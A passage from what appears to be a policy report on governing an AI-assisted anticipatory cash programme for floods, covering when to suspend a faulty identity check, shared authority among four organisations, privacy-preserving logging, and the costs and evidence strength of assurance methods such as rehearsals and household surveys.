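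This alarm can't detect the 1,070 households lost in the first two stages, because they never appear in the payment data. The charity therefore needs a phone line for people not on its list. It should also call community leaders just outside the forecast area and ask whether the water is rising there.

Stopping everything may be the wrong response to an alarm. Suppose 8,000 eligible households are waiting for aid, the identity check has begun to refuse 20% of them, and it can't be repaired until after the flood. Stopping until the repair is done would leave all 8,000 without aid during the flood. Continuing with the faulty check would refuse 1,600 of them, while continuing without it would let 160 people claim twice.

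| Response | Eligible households paid before the flood | Cost of duplicate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the faulty check | 6,400 | $0 |
| Stop all payments | 0 | $0 |
| Suspend the check and keep paying | 8,000 | $9,600 |

Suspending the check is best here. The choice depends on how much harm waiting would do, as in the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. Financial rules may forbid the company to pay people it has not identified, so the organizations need to agree on a substitute in advance, such as confirmation by two local officials. A complete halt makes sense if the money is going to the wrong phone numbers or an armed group has obtained the list.

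The charity should be able to order either response, because it is responsible for the money and knows the households. It needs a duty officer and a deputy whom the other three bodies can reach at any hour. Each body should still be free to stop its own system. The agreement has to cover what the others do when that happens, for example whether the charity keeps using yesterday's forecast if the technology company withdraws today's.

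### Finding time and authority before the flood

A forecast that gives at most seven days' warning leaves no time for an assessment that takes one or two weeks. McElhinney and colleagues say that SAFE AI suits operations already under way and planning for future emergencies. The four bodies therefore have to map the chain, assess the systems and rehearse before the flood season.

Out-of-date data can undermine this preparation. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) estimates that 68% of crisis data across 22 humanitarian operations was available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier. If the programme's population list is several years old, a new model can't make up for the villages missing from the list.

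None of the four bodies controls the others, so the programme would at best have what Reid and colleagues call federated governance. A funder could supply some of the missing authority. At CERF, the UN's emergency fund, when a trigger is reached, an automated process starts allocating money to projects approved in advance. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorses each plan, initially for two years, and could first require a map, a rehearsal and an agreed halt procedure. Organisations that want the money would then have a reason to cooperate, but these requirements would not bind a technology company that publishes its forecasts for free and receives nothing from the fund.

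### What a log could reveal about the people in it

A full log would contain names, faces, phone numbers and locations, along with why each family counts as poor and the day it received cash. Thieves could use it to find people with money, and an armed group could use it to find members of a particular community. McElhinney and colleagues warn that data collected for aid may become accessible for surveillance, and that AI can infer more from it than people expected when they gave it. *AI Risks and Realignments in Humanitarian Crisis Contexts* (Sharma, Rukundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute between those who want maximum transparency to find errors and those who fear that too much would help attackers.

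The programme can reduce the danger by giving each household a random case number. The charity keeps the table that links case numbers to names, and the mobile-money company keeps the phone numbers and photographs it needs. The population office needs no records of individual households. An investigator can join the records by case number and ask for a name only when necessary.

Converting phone numbers into codes with a standard formula is not a safe substitute. If numbers have nine digits, there are only a billion possibilities, so an ordinary computer could calculate the code for each in minutes and identify everyone in the log.

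Recording less also limits what an investigator can find out. The log might show that case 4812 received "no match", but not whether the camera had failed or someone else had tried to collect the money. The mobile-money company could keep the photograph until the appeal period ends, show it only to an authorised investigator, and then delete it.

Summaries have a similar problem. An organisation may hide any figure below ten so that readers cannot identify individuals. If the system refuses all eight households in a hamlet, the published report will not show those refusals. A small team with access to the unpublished figures has to look for such cases.

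The bodies should also tell people before using their records for something new. McElhinney and colleagues argue that training or running an AI system on data collected to deliver aid is a new use and requires fresh disclosure. That would include retraining the eligibility model on the case records, even if the charity kept them only to investigate mistakes.

How much to log depends on who might want the data. In a peaceful district, the minimum record in the table is probably reasonable. Where an armed group is looking for particular families, the charity may do better to keep only daily totals once it has paid people and settled their appeals. Some failures would then be impossible to trace, which harms the families affected, but a leaked list could endanger everyone on it.

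### Cost and strength of evidence

Organisations have little information on what such work costs, so the costs below are guesses for the constructed programme. An evaluation presented to WFP's board (WFP, 2026) found that the agency does not track the cost of its methods for choosing recipients and rarely documents its reasons for using them. It also found that WFP's procedures for verifying recipients and removing duplicates were inconsistent.

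| Method | Cost | What it shows | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and halt procedure | Two staff days per body | Links, shared sources, gaps in authority | Good for links people know about; no evidence on error rates |
| Minimum record | Several days of programming per body, then secure storage | Which stage excluded a household | Strong if all four bodies keep it |
| Community workshops | Two workshops and several weeks of preparation | Objections and problems that staff overlooked | Useful for finding problems; weak on accuracy |
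| Rehearsal with faults | A week of preparation and one day together | Whether staff notice faults and recover | Strong when it finds a weakness; weak when it finds none |
| Monitoring during payment | Two staff and a phone line | Sudden rises in refusals | Strong for the eligibility and identity stages; weak for the first two |
| Household survey | 40 interviewer days | Share of eligible households left out | Strongest on the final result, but arrives after payment |
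| Independent audit | Probably the highest | Whether the other evidence is complete and honest | Depends on access; no shared service for the sector yet |

The household survey deserves more attention than its place at the end of the programme suggests. At $10 a visit, 400 visits would cost $4,000, or 0.7% of the $600,000 in planned payments. Aid organisations already survey people after distributing aid, but often only recipients, so they miss the people a chain has wrongly excluded. Extending the survey to other households would not require access to anyone's AI model.

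The rehearsal has a weaker research basis. Fault injection has exposed failures in software and in teams of LLM agents, but none of that work tested a humanitarian chain with several owners. The rehearsal is still worth a day because each of the three faults could exclude hundreds of households and would be easy to correct before the season.

If the programme has only two days to prepare, it should draw the map, agree who can suspend what, and open the phone line to people who are not on the list. With a few weeks, it could add the minimum record, the rehearsal and a community workshop. The workshop should cover the whole programme, not just one model, and ask residents which families are usually missing from the lists. Their answers could also help choose which settlement to remove in the next rehearsal.
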